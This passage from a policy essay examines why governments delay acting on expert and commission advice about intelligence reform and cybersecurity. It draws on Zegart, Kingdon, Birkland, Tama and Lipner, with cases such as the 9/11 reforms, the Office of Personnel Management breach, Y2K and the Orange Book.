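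Power was probably not the only obstacle. Groover and Fielden argue that cybersecurity is harder to separate from other work than intelligence is. The software that protects a fighter jet is part of the jet, so giving the two separate budgets under separate committees would be impractical. A member could therefore oppose the new committees for reasons other than protecting an existing committee's power. This is a good reason to keep weapons with the Armed Services committees, but the commission had already proposed that. The argument is less convincing for water systems, hospitals and civilian agencies.

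### Would the reforms have helped?

Zegart first published her argument in the journal *International Security*, in *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies* (Zegart, 2005). The journal then ran *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (Zegart, Rovner and Long, 2006), an exchange in which she and two critics, Joshua Rovner and Austin Long, disagreed about whether the agencies had needed such large changes.

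Rovner and Long found her account of bureaucratic inertia "theoretically compelling" but made three objections. They thought she had assumed without good reason that a new threat requires a reorganization, and that she preferred central control whatever the circumstances. They also denied that the September 11 attacks resulted from a failure to adapt, arguing that the agencies had given accurate warning of the terrorist threat and good warning of the coming attacks. They called September 11 a "national failure" rather than an intelligence failure.

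The first two objections are fairly strong. A recommendation isn't right just because a distinguished commission made it, and the example of the nine analysts shows that a new structure can hide information as easily as an old one. The National Interest's *Unintelligent Design* also questioned whether more centralization was a good thing, and called the office that now leads the intelligence agencies "a lemon."

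The third objection depends on what counts as a warning. Zegart agrees that the agencies had warned of the general danger, since Tenet told Congress three years in a row that bin Laden was determined to attack American targets. Their warning of the actual plot is harder to call good, because three FBI offices each had a clue and did not know about the others. A critic in Responsible Statecraft (2021) who thinks the broader intelligence work succeeded still counts the failure to uncover the plot as a tactical failure.

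Zegart is cautious about whether the proposed reforms would have prevented the attacks, writing in her book that "no one will ever know" whether anyone could have stopped them. She claims that organizational weaknesses made the CIA miss 11 opportunities to disrupt the plot and the FBI miss 12. The attacks might have happened even if the agencies had taken those opportunities. If the CIA had kept al-Mihdhar out of the country, for example, al Qaeda might have sent someone else.

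Zegart also had to show that she was not relying on hindsight. In the blog post *9/11* (2007), she answered that she had spent two years tracking recommendations experts made before the attacks. In the book she adds that 84 percent of them dealt with shortcomings that official investigators later identified. This is good evidence that people knew about the problems, but weaker evidence that the proposed solutions would have worked. The earlier reports may also have influenced the investigators.

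Responsible Statecraft challenges a different part of her argument, the idea that agencies need outside pressure to overcome internal resistance. According to the article, the CIA disproved this when it brought together officers from separate parts of the agency to create its counterterrorism center, and later added a unit devoted to bin Laden. This does show that an agency can create a new office by itself. But the employee who saw no duty to put al-Mihdhar on a watch list was talking about that same bin Laden unit, so the CIA's habits had changed more slowly than its structure.

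Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief at the time, blamed leaders more than organizations. Clinton's senior officials had met daily in December 1999 to prevent attacks around the new year, and Clarke thought similar meetings in the summer of 2001 would have brought out what the FBI already knew. Zegart replies that the main success of that December came from a customs inspector, Diana Dean, who stopped a nervous driver with explosives in his car. Dean had received no special alert, and the 9/11 Commission found that the concern in Washington played no role in the arrest. The meetings may still have helped officials follow up leads from the arrest. The case is a reason to doubt that appointing a senior official will change what people do several levels below, though one case can't settle how much leaders matter.

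### Cheap changes and costly ones

On Zegart's account, whether an agency adopts a change depends more on whose agreement it needs than on whether the change is worth the price. An agency would manage cheap changes that its own head can order, even if they achieve little, but would struggle with changes that take money or authority from someone else, even if they would clearly pay for themselves. Economists would instead expect an agency that bears its own losses to buy any protection worth the price.

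The Pentagon's 2001 ratings fit this view fairly well. The only green was for naming an accountable official, and the expensive plan to maintain essential systems got a red. It is harder to explain why measuring readiness, which should have been cheap, also got a red, or why the department found a large amount of extra money for basic protective measures, which shows it could move large sums when it wanted to.

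The GAO's figures fit this view better. Agencies carried out nearly all of its narrow technical recommendations but fewer than half of those on national strategy and oversight. Zegart counted few intelligence reforms as fully implemented, and several of those were only recommendations to study a problem further.

An expensive change can also fail inside one agency even when nobody outside it objects. After September 2001, the FBI's new director, Robert Mueller, had the support of Congress and the White House to replace paper case files with an electronic system. By February 2005, the FBI had spent $170 million on one that did not work. The bureau lacked people who could manage such a large project, and no law or extra authority would have supplied them quickly.

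Zegart's explanation also predicts which reforms will meet resistance better than it predicts when one will pass. In 2004 the Pentagon repeated the argument that had helped defeat the intelligence bills of 1992, but Congress passed a reform anyway, three years after the September 11 attacks.

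## The view that only disasters bring action

In 1971 James Schlesinger, then at the White House budget office, outlined the post of director of national intelligence. Later studies kept returning to the idea, but Congress did not create the post until 2004, after the September 11 attacks had killed nearly 3,000 people. Some computer security experts expect officials to put off their advice in the same way until a catastrophe forces them to act.

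### Why warnings did not create urgency

In 2007, a National Research Council committee asked, "Why has little action occurred?" It listed warnings going back to a 1973 Air Force study of how easily people had broken into computers. The committee granted that it was "somewhat unfair" to say nobody had acted in the previous 15 years, since vendors had improved their products and some of the public concern about security after September 11 had spread to computers. But it thought the response was nowhere near adequate, and it gave three reasons why so little had been done.

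One possible reason for inaction was that published reports described the threat too vaguely to persuade anyone. Victims were reluctant to discuss attacks, and the government kept other information secret. RAND was conducting a national survey of computer security that might have helped, but the two departments sponsoring it ended it before it was complete. The committee doubted that this reason explained much, because it thought decision makers very probably already had enough information.

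Another was that decision makers discount future harm too heavily. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million today and will prevent a loss of $100 million in ten years. A manager who discounts future money at 3 percent a year will buy it, because avoiding that loss is worth about $74 million today. At 10 percent, the value falls to about $39 million, and the manager will turn the safeguard down. If officials discount future harm that heavily, the committee wrote, "nothing short of a highly visible and perhaps ongoing cyber-disaster" will move them.

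The remaining reason was the externality, since the people who decide do not bear most of the cost of inaction.

The committee borrowed part of this explanation from Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins's 2004 work on "predictable surprises," which catch people off guard even though they had all the information needed to foresee them. The problem gets worse over time, and leaders know that it exists and will not solve itself. Fixing it costs money now, while the benefits are uncertain and come later, and some of the people whose help is needed do better if nothing changes.

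Bazerman and Watkins thought individuals, organizations and politics each contribute to the delay. People find it hard to act on a problem they have never experienced. Organizations fail to combine the information held in their different parts. Politicians avoid measures that impose burdens now when the benefits will almost certainly arrive after they have left office. If a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, an official who serves three years has about an 86 percent chance of leaving office before it happens.

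This fits computer security well in most respects, but "predictable" is too strong a word for an attack whose date, target and method nobody knows. The committee also did not test its three reasons against cases in which governments had acted. Political scientists have done more of this testing.

### How a disaster can help a proposal

The best-known account of why governments take up some problems and not others comes from John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health and transportation policy in Washington for a 1984 book. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarizes it as three "streams" that usually develop separately. In the first, people come to see a situation as a problem government should solve. In the second, experts work out proposals, often without a particular event in mind. The third is politics, including elections, interest groups and the public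 mood. A proposal has a good chance only in the short periods when all three come together, which Kingdon called policy windows. Advocates, whom he called policy entrepreneurs, keep a proposal ready and try to attach it to a problem when a window opens.

A panel report belongs to the second stream. On this account, even an excellent report can sit unused for years, possibly through no fault of the panel, because the other two streams have not caught up with it.

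Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a disaster that pushes a problem onto the agenda, but also for a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster*, which compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, made the idea easier to study by narrowing it. It defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or group, or shows that such harm is possible, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time.

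The clearest example of a disaster bringing action is the 1989 oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez off Alaska. It ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. But DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, point out that many disasters bring no such change. School shootings get enormous attention in the United States but seldom lead to new policy, because each side uses the attention to promote its own explanation. They also cite research suggesting that a single event is usually not enough, and that opportunities for policy change arise as experience of a problem accumulates.

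Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, revised his earlier theory in the same direction. He had suggested that disasters lead people to learn about the real problems behind them, but he now calls this "at best incomplete". An event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but it may also change nothing. He calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell how much influence one will have until afterward. This is a problem for the claim that only disasters bring action, because the claim can never be wrong if we count an event as a real disaster only when action follows it.

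Many computer attacks also fit Birkland's definition badly. Spies may be inside a network for months before anyone notices, and the harm is scattered among organizations that would rather not discuss it. Public attention to disasters in general may also be weakening. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* used Google searches to compare public interest in 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic, and found significantly less interest in the later two groups. Searches are a rough guide to what legislators will do, though, and six hurricanes per group is a small sample.

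### Which commissions succeeded

In *US Intelligence Community Reform Studies Since 1947* (2005), written for the CIA, Warner and McDonald judged that four of the 14 official studies they reviewed had substantial success.

| Study | What preceded the changes | Sudden shock? |
|---|---|---|
| Dulles Report, 1949 | The Korean War began in June 1950 and caught the CIA unprepared; a new director then used the report to reorganize the agency | Yes, but after the report |
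| Schlesinger Report, 1971 | President Nixon wanted to cut spending as the Vietnam War wound down | No |
| Church Committee, 1976 | Newspapers had exposed CIA spying on Americans, and the war had divided the country over foreign policy | A scandal, but no disaster |
| 9/11 Commission, 2004 | The September 11 attacks, and the false reports of Iraqi weapons | Yes |

So two of the four followed a disaster, and a third followed a scandal, which may also count as a shock. The Dulles Report is the best example of delayed action on advice. The National Security Council had tentatively approved its proposals more than a year before the war, but little happened until the war began.

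Five of the 14 studies appeared in 1975 and 1976, in the same atmosphere of scandal, but only the Church Committee's made the list of successes. A House committee under Otis Pike investigated the intelligence agencies at the same time as Church's Senate committee, and Warner and McDonald judged that it "achieved little or nothing". A shock can also push a study aside, as the September 11 attacks did to a review of intelligence that Brent Scowcroft was leading for the White House.

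Warner and McDonald thought several other factors helped, including a powerful sponsor, clear writing and a chairman who later ran the CIA. They noticed that the influential studies before 2004 mostly moved power toward the CIA's director or the secretary of defense. Fourteen cases are too few to determine how much each factor contributed.

In *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011), the political scientist Jordan Tama analyzed a larger sample, all 51 commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. He expected commissions to have more impact if they followed a crisis, if the executive branch created them, or if they had a narrow task.

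In *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012) discussed the results with Tama and described his two measures. Tama checked how many of a commission's main recommendations the government had adopted, at least in part, within two years. He also asked 209 people, including commissioners, their staff and government officials, to rate a commission's effect on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large) in interviews. The median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

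FDD's *Recipe for Success* (2025) found that commissions the executive branch created in response to a crisis had about half of their recommendations implemented on average, compared with about 31 percent for commissions formed without a crisis. Some of that difference may come from who created the commission. But even the lower figure contradicts the strongest version of the view, that only disasters bring action, because governments adopted that advice without a crisis.

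The interview scores are less convincing. Loch Johnson, a reviewer in the roundtable, complained that a 2000 commission on terrorism scored 3.08 even though the government had adopted none of its main proposals in the next year and a half. The Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence, which he thought had more lasting influence, scored only 2.78. Johnson was not neutral, since he had worked for Aspin-Brown, but some scores did rest on as few as two interviews. Tama replied that interviews could reveal behind-the-scenes influence that would not show up in a count of laws.

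Commissions may also get credit for changes that would have happened anyway. A government will probably spend more on guarding embassies after a bombing, whether or not a commission recommends it. Tama used case studies and interviews to look for changes that commissions had actually caused, and some of the cases are persuasive. For example, the Hart-Rudman Commission proposed a homeland security agency early in 2001, but President Bush and Vice President Cheney declined a briefing on its recommendations. After the September 11 attacks made the issue urgent, Senator Joseph Lieberman took up the proposal, and Congress created the department in November 2002.

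Tama counted recommendations that were adopted, because commissions have usually disbanded before anyone carries out their advice. Zegart counted only those that were fully implemented, and Tama thinks this difference partly explains why his results look so much better than hers. He also notes that the commissions she studied did their work in the 1990s, when intelligence agencies faced no major crisis.

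Even after a disaster, a recommendation can be adopted without being fully implemented. Drawing on his time in the new intelligence director's office, Neary (2010) concluded in *Intelligence Reform, 2001–2009* that the agencies had improved but remained "fundamentally unreformed". The 2004 law gave the director more control over budgets but protected the existing powers of the departments that ran most of the agencies. Agencies could stall by claiming that the director was interfering with those powers, and President Bush did not restrict this tactic until July 2008. The September 11 attacks had been enough to get the law through Congress, but the Pentagon's allies were still able to weaken it before it passed.

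Advisers have since told new panels about findings like Tama's. The *Commission Best Practices Briefing* (2020), from the records of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), warned that panels can find it relatively hard to get their advice adopted when there is no perceived crisis, especially if vested interests oppose it.

### What computer attacks have changed

Computer attacks rarely kill people, unlike the events that commissions on terrorism and intelligence deal with, so they are a harder test of whether a shock is enough to bring action. The table lists the main American responses to four well-known incidents. "Existing advice" means that a panel, an auditor or an earlier president had already asked for much the same thing.

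| Incident | Action on existing advice | New measures |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, November 1988 | Little | An emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University |
| Office of Personnel Management breach, disclosed in June 2015 | A 30-day campaign for stronger logins and quicker repairs; laws on logins and on voluntary information sharing | A new bureau for background checks, with computers run by the Pentagon |
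| SolarWinds, December 2020, and Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Orders for stronger logins and encryption; trial security labels for connected devices; the 2022 reporting law | Binding rules for pipelines; a board to investigate major incidents |

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early Internet and overloaded the computers it reached. A common but rough estimate is that it infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of those connected. The Pentagon's research agency set up the response team within weeks, but vendors changed more slowly. One of the flaws Morris exploited let an outsider take control of a program by sending it more data than it had room for. In 2001 the Code Red worm used the same general kind of flaw to infect more than 350,000 computers.

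The breach at the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the government's staff records, exposed background checks and other sensitive data on 21.5 million people. Many officials in charge of the response were probably among them, so the breach was close to what Kingdon meant by personal experience. In 2004, President Bush had ordered agencies to adopt a common identity card for their buildings and computers. Eleven years later, only 42 percent of users at civilian agencies logged in with more than a password. During the 30-day campaign that followed the breach, that share rose to 72 percent.

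Congress passed a law that December requiring stronger logins, but agencies still had not finished adopting them by May 2021, when President Biden ordered them to do so within 180 days.

In November 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management also recommended that the agency consider shutting down systems that lacked a valid security approval, but the agency kept them running. The intruders had already copied the background investigation files that summer, so a shutdown could at best have protected some of the data they took later.

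In the SolarWinds campaign, Russian spies hid their code in updates to a network management program that about 18,000 customers installed. They then broke into at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Five months later, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's business computers. The company shut down a line that carries almost half of the East Coast's fuel, and drivers lined up at gas stations. Biden signed his order five days after the attack, but his staff had been drafting it since SolarWinds. Its trial security labels resembled what a 2016 commission had requested, and President Obama had set up that commission in the months after the personnel breach.

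Shocks therefore seem to have mostly revived existing requests, at least since 2015. The new measures were often organizations, which a government can announce quickly. The division into old and new is approximate, since most new measures have some precedent. For example, the board that investigates major incidents copied the government's plane crash investigations, and the National Research Council had already pointed to aviation as a model.

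The Solarium Commission seems to be only a partial exception. Congress set it up without any particular crisis and gave it a broad task. FDD reports that within two years the government had fully or partly implemented 58 percent of its original recommendations, which is above Tama's average for crisis commissions. But those two years, from March 2020 to March 2022, included both SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline. In the first year, only 22 percent of the recommendations were fully implemented, with another 13 percent close to it.

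The dates of the first year's successes are better evidence. The annual defense bill contained 22 of the commission's provisions, including the one creating the national cyber director. Both houses had passed the bill with veto-proof majorities by December 11, 2020, two days before the SolarWinds breach became public, so creating that office did not require a computer disaster. The pandemic may have helped by disrupting ordinary lobbying when legislators were looking for material and the commission's staff already had proposals drafted as legislation.

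FDD's memo also says that three-quarters of the recommendations had been implemented after five years. Nextgov's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission turns five years old* (2025) put adoption at 80 percent. Both figures apparently include partly implemented recommendations, unlike the 35 percent in FDD's 2025 annual report.

### A deadline instead of a disaster

The year 2000 problem is a stronger counterexample, because governments and companies acted on a very large scale before anything had gone wrong. Programmers had long saved space by storing years as two digits, so on January 1, 2000, a computer might read "00" as 1900 and get a date comparison wrong. An error in one system could also disrupt others connected to it. The National Research Council noted that people knew exactly when the failures would start, though not how widespread or serious they would be.

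Programmers had been warning about the Year 2000 problem since the 1970s, but most organizations did little until the mid-1990s. President Clinton appointed a coordinator in 1998, a House subcommittee chairman publicly graded each agency's progress, and Congress gave legal protection to companies that shared information about their repairs. Federal agencies spent more than $8 billion. By mid-December 1999 they reported that 99.9 percent of their most important systems were ready, and few serious failures followed in the new year.

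The deadline removed the main reason for waiting, because an official in 1998 could not hope that the problem would arrive after the next election or not at all. The problem was also easier because engineers understood the fault and could test for it, and no attacker was looking for a way around the repair. A company that ignored the fault risked shutdowns and lawsuits, so it would have borne much of the cost itself.

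We also can't be sure how much of the work was necessary, because countries such as Italy and Russia prepared much less and still had few serious failures. The episode is good evidence that a government can mobilize without a disaster, but weaker evidence that a deadline makes it spend the right amount.

The committee asked how to create similar urgency for computer attacks, which have no natural deadline. It suggested an authoritative assessment of the threat and indirect pressure, such as having auditors and insurers take security into account. It conceded that these would be less compelling than a date that nobody can move. For instance, CISA missed its 2025 deadline for the incident reporting rule, and no computers failed as a result.

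### What governments do in a hurry

Even if disasters bring action, it may be the wrong action. The 2007 committee feared that if nobody studied liability and regulation in advance, the government might adopt poor versions of them, "imposed hastily in the wake of a crisis". DeLeo and colleagues, writing about disasters in general, argue that a new law does not show that anyone has learned anything, because many such laws just give more money to existing programs, with no check on whether those programs work.

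In a small but clear example from the 2004 intelligence law, Congress barred the new director's office from sharing premises with any other agency's headquarters and set a short deadline for moving out. Neary writes that the office had to choose among poor temporary sites and went to an air force base in an isolated part of Washington. At least a tenth of the staff left, many because they were unwilling to make the commute. Two years later the office moved back to Virginia and lost more people. The rule was meant to show the director's independence from the CIA, but it weakened the staff who were supposed to carry out the reform.

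The pipeline rules began badly too. The Transportation Security Administration had the power to issue binding rules from 2001 but relied on voluntary guidelines, and in 2014 it had the equivalent of one full-time employee working on pipeline security. It issued its first binding directive within three weeks of the Colonial attack and a much more detailed one in July 2021. Pipeline companies objected that some of the required measures suited office computers better than the equipment that controls pumps and valves. A year later the agency replaced the required measures with goals that each company could meet in its own way.

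That history can support either side. Officials wrote a poor rule in a hurry, but they fixed it in a year, and the slower alternative had been no rule at all. The 2015 login campaign also moved fast, but security specialists had recommended the measure for years. Delay can also be a political tactic, and Birkland explains that opponents of a change after a disaster try to slow the debate until the alarm fades and everyone starts to notice the cost.

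Having a proposal ready reduces the risk of haste, but advocates will use whatever has just happened to promote it, whether or not it addresses the cause. Days after the government disclosed the personnel breach in 2015, Senate leaders cited it when they tried to pass the voluntary information-sharing bill, a version of which became law that December. The bill had been pending for years and may well have been worth passing, but the breach happened because a federal agency had neglected its own systems, and more sharing by private companies would have done little to prevent it.

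## The view that the advice itself is at fault

Some critics think panels often choose the wrong remedy or describe it too vaguely for anyone to carry out. For example, panels had been recommending more information sharing since 1997, but it would have done little to protect the Office of Personnel Management from the breach disclosed in 2015. If the critics are right, panels are to blame for some of the neglect, and officials sometimes showed good judgment in not following their advice.

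### How panels write their advice

In 2002, the National Research Council told policymakers to "consider legislative responses" to poor security, but it did not say which kinds of harm a law should cover or how much a company might have to pay. A legislator who agreed would still have had to design the law from scratch.

Critics have long faulted commissions for vague advice. *Breaking the Entitlements Deadlock with a Presidential Commission* (Moore, 1985) cites a GAO evaluation that found commission reports too general for Congress to act on. Moore's example was a 1969 commission on violence, which made broad recommendations about reorganizing criminal justice that officials mostly ignored. By contrast, Brent Scowcroft's 1983 commission on the MX missile gave the administration a detailed package to take to Congress. With that package, the administration won in the House, where it had been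 falling 50 to 100 votes short. But Scowcroft had advantages besides precise drafting, because President Reagan wanted the missile and had picked a chairman who insisted on including it.

Panels also have a reason to be vague. Drawing on his time as a senior staff member of a commission on public land, Hagenstein (1977) observed in *Commissions and Public Land Policies* that most commissions want a unanimous report and often get one by making "fuzzy recommendations". A commissioner who used to run an agency, for example, may vote against a report that recommends cutting that agency's funding. Being specific is therefore risky too, because a divided report is easier to dismiss.

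Other advice is clear enough but isn't addressed to anyone who could follow it. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission wrote that effective international norms for computer attacks "will not emerge without American leadership". In *Cyber Solarium and the Sunset of Cybersecurity* (2020), James Lewis, the director of technology policy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which had convened the 2008 commission, agreed about the norms. But he thought that only the president and the secretary of state could lead such an effort. He also thought the commissioners had played down the president's role throughout, though he found this understandable in a bipartisan commission. The commissioners had also asked for a new State Department bureau under an assistant secretary, so part of their advice did name someone to carry it out.

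The Ware report of 1970 had a stranger version of this problem. It warned that "the average commercial software" would not give the Pentagon the protection it needed. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts that the Pentagon classified the report, so only people in the national security community could read it. That excluded many of the programmers who wrote commercial software.

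Panels also ask for too much at once. The Solarium Commission's report sorted more than 80 recommendations into "six key pillars", which grouped them by subject but didn't show which to do first. Lewis thought the report was modeled on the 9/11 Commission and its "long laundry list of recommendations". The Solarium commissioners did mark some recommendations as key and others as supporting, but dozens were key. An official with a list like this can do only the easy items and still truthfully report progress.

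A long list of recommendations does not always prevent action, however. In 2005 a commission on intelligence about foreign weapons, led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, made 74 proposals. According to Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, President Bush ordered agency heads to explain their plans for each one, and his homeland security adviser met with them often to press for those they resisted. Length is probably more of a problem when nobody with authority is working through the list.

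### Warnings that may have been inflated

The most serious charge is that panels have misjudged the threat. The 2008 commission told the incoming president that protecting cyberspace was "a battle we are losing". In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), Brito and Watkins of the Mercatus Center, a research center that generally favors less regulation, found little in the commission's report to support this. They called the problem threat inflation, political scientists' term for elites raising more alarm than a disinterested analysis would justify.

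The commissioners noted that outsiders probed Defense Department computers "hundreds of thousands of times each day". Brito and Watkins compared a probe to trying a doorknob. Any beginner can do it, and the number of attempts does not show whether anyone got in. They also objected that people often cited attacks on government computers as a reason to regulate private ones.

They saw a parallel with the months before the Iraq war, when journalists repeated officials' claims about weapons, which the public could not check. They also suspected that security contractors were helping to create demand for their own services. The parallel is imperfect because a few officials controlled most of the evidence about Iraq, while companies, independent researchers and foreign governments all discover computer attacks. But the 2008 commissioners had received classified briefings, so readers could not tell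 whether the commission had better evidence than it published.

Lewis had been the project director of that 2008 commission. Twelve years later, he made a similar complaint about the Solarium Commission, whose report opens with an imagined view of a ruined Washington from across the river. He called this "frivolous" because pundits had been predicting a catastrophic computer attack since the 1990s and none had come. He wanted officials to give the recommendations about "imaginary catastrophes" a low priority or ignore them.

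One of those recommendations was to make plans for restarting the economy after a disastrous attack. Lewis expected Congress to underfund them, as it had underfunded civil defense in the 1960s, and he expected companies to resist spending money with no return. He also objected to the commission's reliance on deterring attackers by threatening to punish them, which he said had failed routinely since the beginning of the Internet. Still, he thought the report contained "much of value" apart from the catastrophes.

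Anthony Rutkowski, who had worked for many years in international standards bodies, thought the commission had been too timid, and no revision of its report could have satisfied both him and Lewis. In CircleID's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission Report* (2020), he dismissed most of the recommendations as "standard Beltway mantras". He blamed the government for pushing the Internet's basic technology into public networks in the 1990s without even minimal security rules, and thought the commissioners had not addressed that problem.

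Attacks have since done a lot of harm without ruining a city. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program that Russia had aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate. In February 2024 criminals disabled Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims, and many hospitals and pharmacies struggled for weeks to get paid. An attack in September 2025 stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks, and Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that it cost the country £1.9 billion.

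One warning that Brito and Watkins criticized now looks much better supported. The 2008 commissioners wrote that weak systems had "allowed opponents to map our vulnerabilities and plan their attacks". In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport operators, and in some cases had kept their access for at least five years. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt those services if a conflict broke out. Brito and Watkins were right that the commission had published too little evidence, but that doesn't mean the commission was wrong.

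Lewis's prediction has held up so far. By early December 2026, no publicly known computer attack had killed people on anything like the scale of September 11. But 25 years without such an attack is weak evidence about rare disasters. If the chance of a catastrophe were 3 percent a year, there would be a 47 percent chance of seeing none in 25 years. At 10 percent a year, that falls to 7 percent. The record therefore counts heavily against people who thought a catastrophe was imminent, but only a little against those who wanted some protection against an unlikely one.

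The past may also be a poor guide because attackers are gaining new abilities. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. The hackers broke into a few of them.

Plans for a catastrophe can also help after an accident. When flights stopped across the country in November 2026, officials saw no sign of a coordinated attack, but airlines and airports still had to recover. This weakens Lewis's case for ignoring the recovery plans, although it doesn't show how much the government should spend on them.

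### Panels as a way to delay

Another possibility is that governments appoint panels to postpone a decision or deflect blame, and never intend to do much with the advice. Herbert Hoover wrote in his memoirs that he had created commissions chiefly to keep troublesome people occupied (Tama, 2011, *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*). During the 2008 campaign, Barack Obama mocked John McCain's proposal for a commission as "Washington-speak for 'we'll get back to you later'", though he later appointed several himself.

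Zegart has studied every presidential commission over a 20-year period. In KPBS's *Once A Critic, Obama Now Embraces Commissions* (2010), she called them "almost worthless in terms of policy impact" but said they had "tremendous political value". Her 2004 article "Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes" sorted commissions by purpose. Some are supposed to win over the public, others to inform officials or bring rival interests to an agreement. A commission that changed no policy might therefore still have given the president what he wanted.

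The main evidence on the other side comes from the political scientist Thomas Wolanin, whose 1975 book covered 99 presidential commissions from Truman to Nixon. He ranked five purposes by how often presidents had them, with working out what policy to adopt first and managing or avoiding an issue last. According to Hagenstein, Wolanin found that presidents had supported significant recommendations from 68 percent of the commissions, and that the government had carried out significant recommendations from 58 percent. This test is easy to pass, because a commission with 80 recommendations could apparently count as a success if the government acted on one important one.

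Moore reported that when presidents proposed measures based on a commission's advice, Congress passed them more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for presidents' domestic proposals in general. The difference may partly reflect which proposals presidents chose to send to Congress.

Politicians also seem to be using commissions more often for difficult problems. In *Investigations Done Right and Wrong*, Light (2013) listed 100 major investigations by Congress and presidents since 1945. His figures imply that commissions conducted six of those that began before President Nixon resigned and 20 of those that began afterward. Light thinks politicians still use commissions to "kick the can", but also, increasingly, to get around a deadlock.

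Presidents can apparently look busy while delaying action, without losing public approval. Miller and Reeves (2017), in *Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions*, ran four survey experiments on several issues and found no significant difference in approval between a president who acted directly and one who handed the problem to a commission. The result also suggests that a commission does not make a policy more credible to the public, although it may do so for legislators.

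A commission can bring change whatever the president's motive for appointing it. Bush created the Robb-Silberman commission to relieve the pressure on him after inspectors found no banned weapons in Iraq, and few people expected much from it. But its report led him to merge the FBI's intelligence and counterterrorism work into a new national security branch, over the objections of the bureau's director. Officials told Tama that this would not have happened without the report. In his larger study, commissions formed under pressure tended to bring more change than those formed to promote a policy.

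In cyber security, the timing of Obama's 2016 commission looks the most suspicious. He created it in February of his last year in office and asked for its report by early December, which left him about seven weeks to act. That schedule would make sense if he wanted to avoid a fight over regulation, but also if he meant the advice for his successor, as the 2008 commission meant its own.

### The Orange Book

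Sometimes the government follows a panel's advice and benefits little. Ware's task force asked for research, security standards and an agent to certify systems, and by 1983 the Pentagon had provided all three.

The Air Force had a practical need for secure computers. Its airlift command flew mostly unclassified missions but occasionally had to keep one secret, and it wanted people without security clearances to go on using the same computers. Ware's group had warned that nobody could yet build a system safe enough for this. In 1972 an Air Force panel that included several veterans of Ware's group proposed a research program to build one, and estimated that doing without such computers cost $100 million a year. Air Force headquarters never fully funded the main project, which collapsed in 1976.

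The Pentagon then decided to publish criteria and test products that companies already sold, instead of paying contractors to build secure computers. It set up an evaluation center at the National Security Agency in 1981 and published the criteria, known as the Orange Book for the color of the cover, in August 1983. Lipner, who had reviewed the drafts, gives the number of evaluations in each class.

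| Orange Book class | What the system does | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | Lets users decide who may see their files; C2 also keeps records of what each user does | 33 |
| B1 | Also labels files as secret, top secret and so on, and enforces the labels whatever the user wants | 28 |
| B2, B3 and A1 | Enforces the labels with a design that evaluators can examine more and more rigorously | 15 |

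The center expected vendors to start at C2, add labels and then move quickly to the top classes, which were the point of the program. But over 15 years, only 15 of the 76 evaluations were in those classes, and some of those were for new versions of the same product.

Highly secure systems had too few buyers. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, canceled its most secure system in 1990 for this reason. IBM built a B2 system for personal computers, then stopped selling it and gave it to a consulting firm. Private companies did not classify their files the way the military did, so they had little use for classification labels.

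The labels were also awkward for the military. Suppose an officer has a secret message open and wants to copy one harmless sentence from it into an unclassified email. The computer cannot determine that the sentence is harmless, so it blocks the copy. The Naval Research Laboratory tried a message system based on these rules and found it almost unusable. Designers could exempt trusted programs, but each exemption weakened the guarantee that had justified the rules.

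Vendors found evaluation slow and unpredictable. A 1982 draft had named IBM's security product RACF as a likely C2, but in 1984 the center gave it only a C1, apparently because RACF did not ensure that new files contained nothing left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this safeguard would slow the computer too much. Evaluators later demanded detailed design documents even for the lower classes, where the Orange Book required little. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but were not used by the vendors' own programmers.

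Schaefer points out in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the criteria were explicitly for standalone computers. But by the 1990s, offices were connecting their machines to one another and to the Internet.

The program did better when the government set a less demanding standard. In 1987 a federal committee told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluations became more common, and soon agencies found it hard to buy a commercial operating system that had not passed one. The C2 features are now standard, though Lipner is unsure whether vendors would have added them anyway.

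Passing an evaluation did not make a product much safer. In the late 1990s, independent researchers showed that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others, and in 2014 the American successor program concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book appears to have done more harm than good, mainly because it diverted researchers and vendors to features that customers never used. He later spent years at Microsoft, so he knows the vendors' side of this history best.

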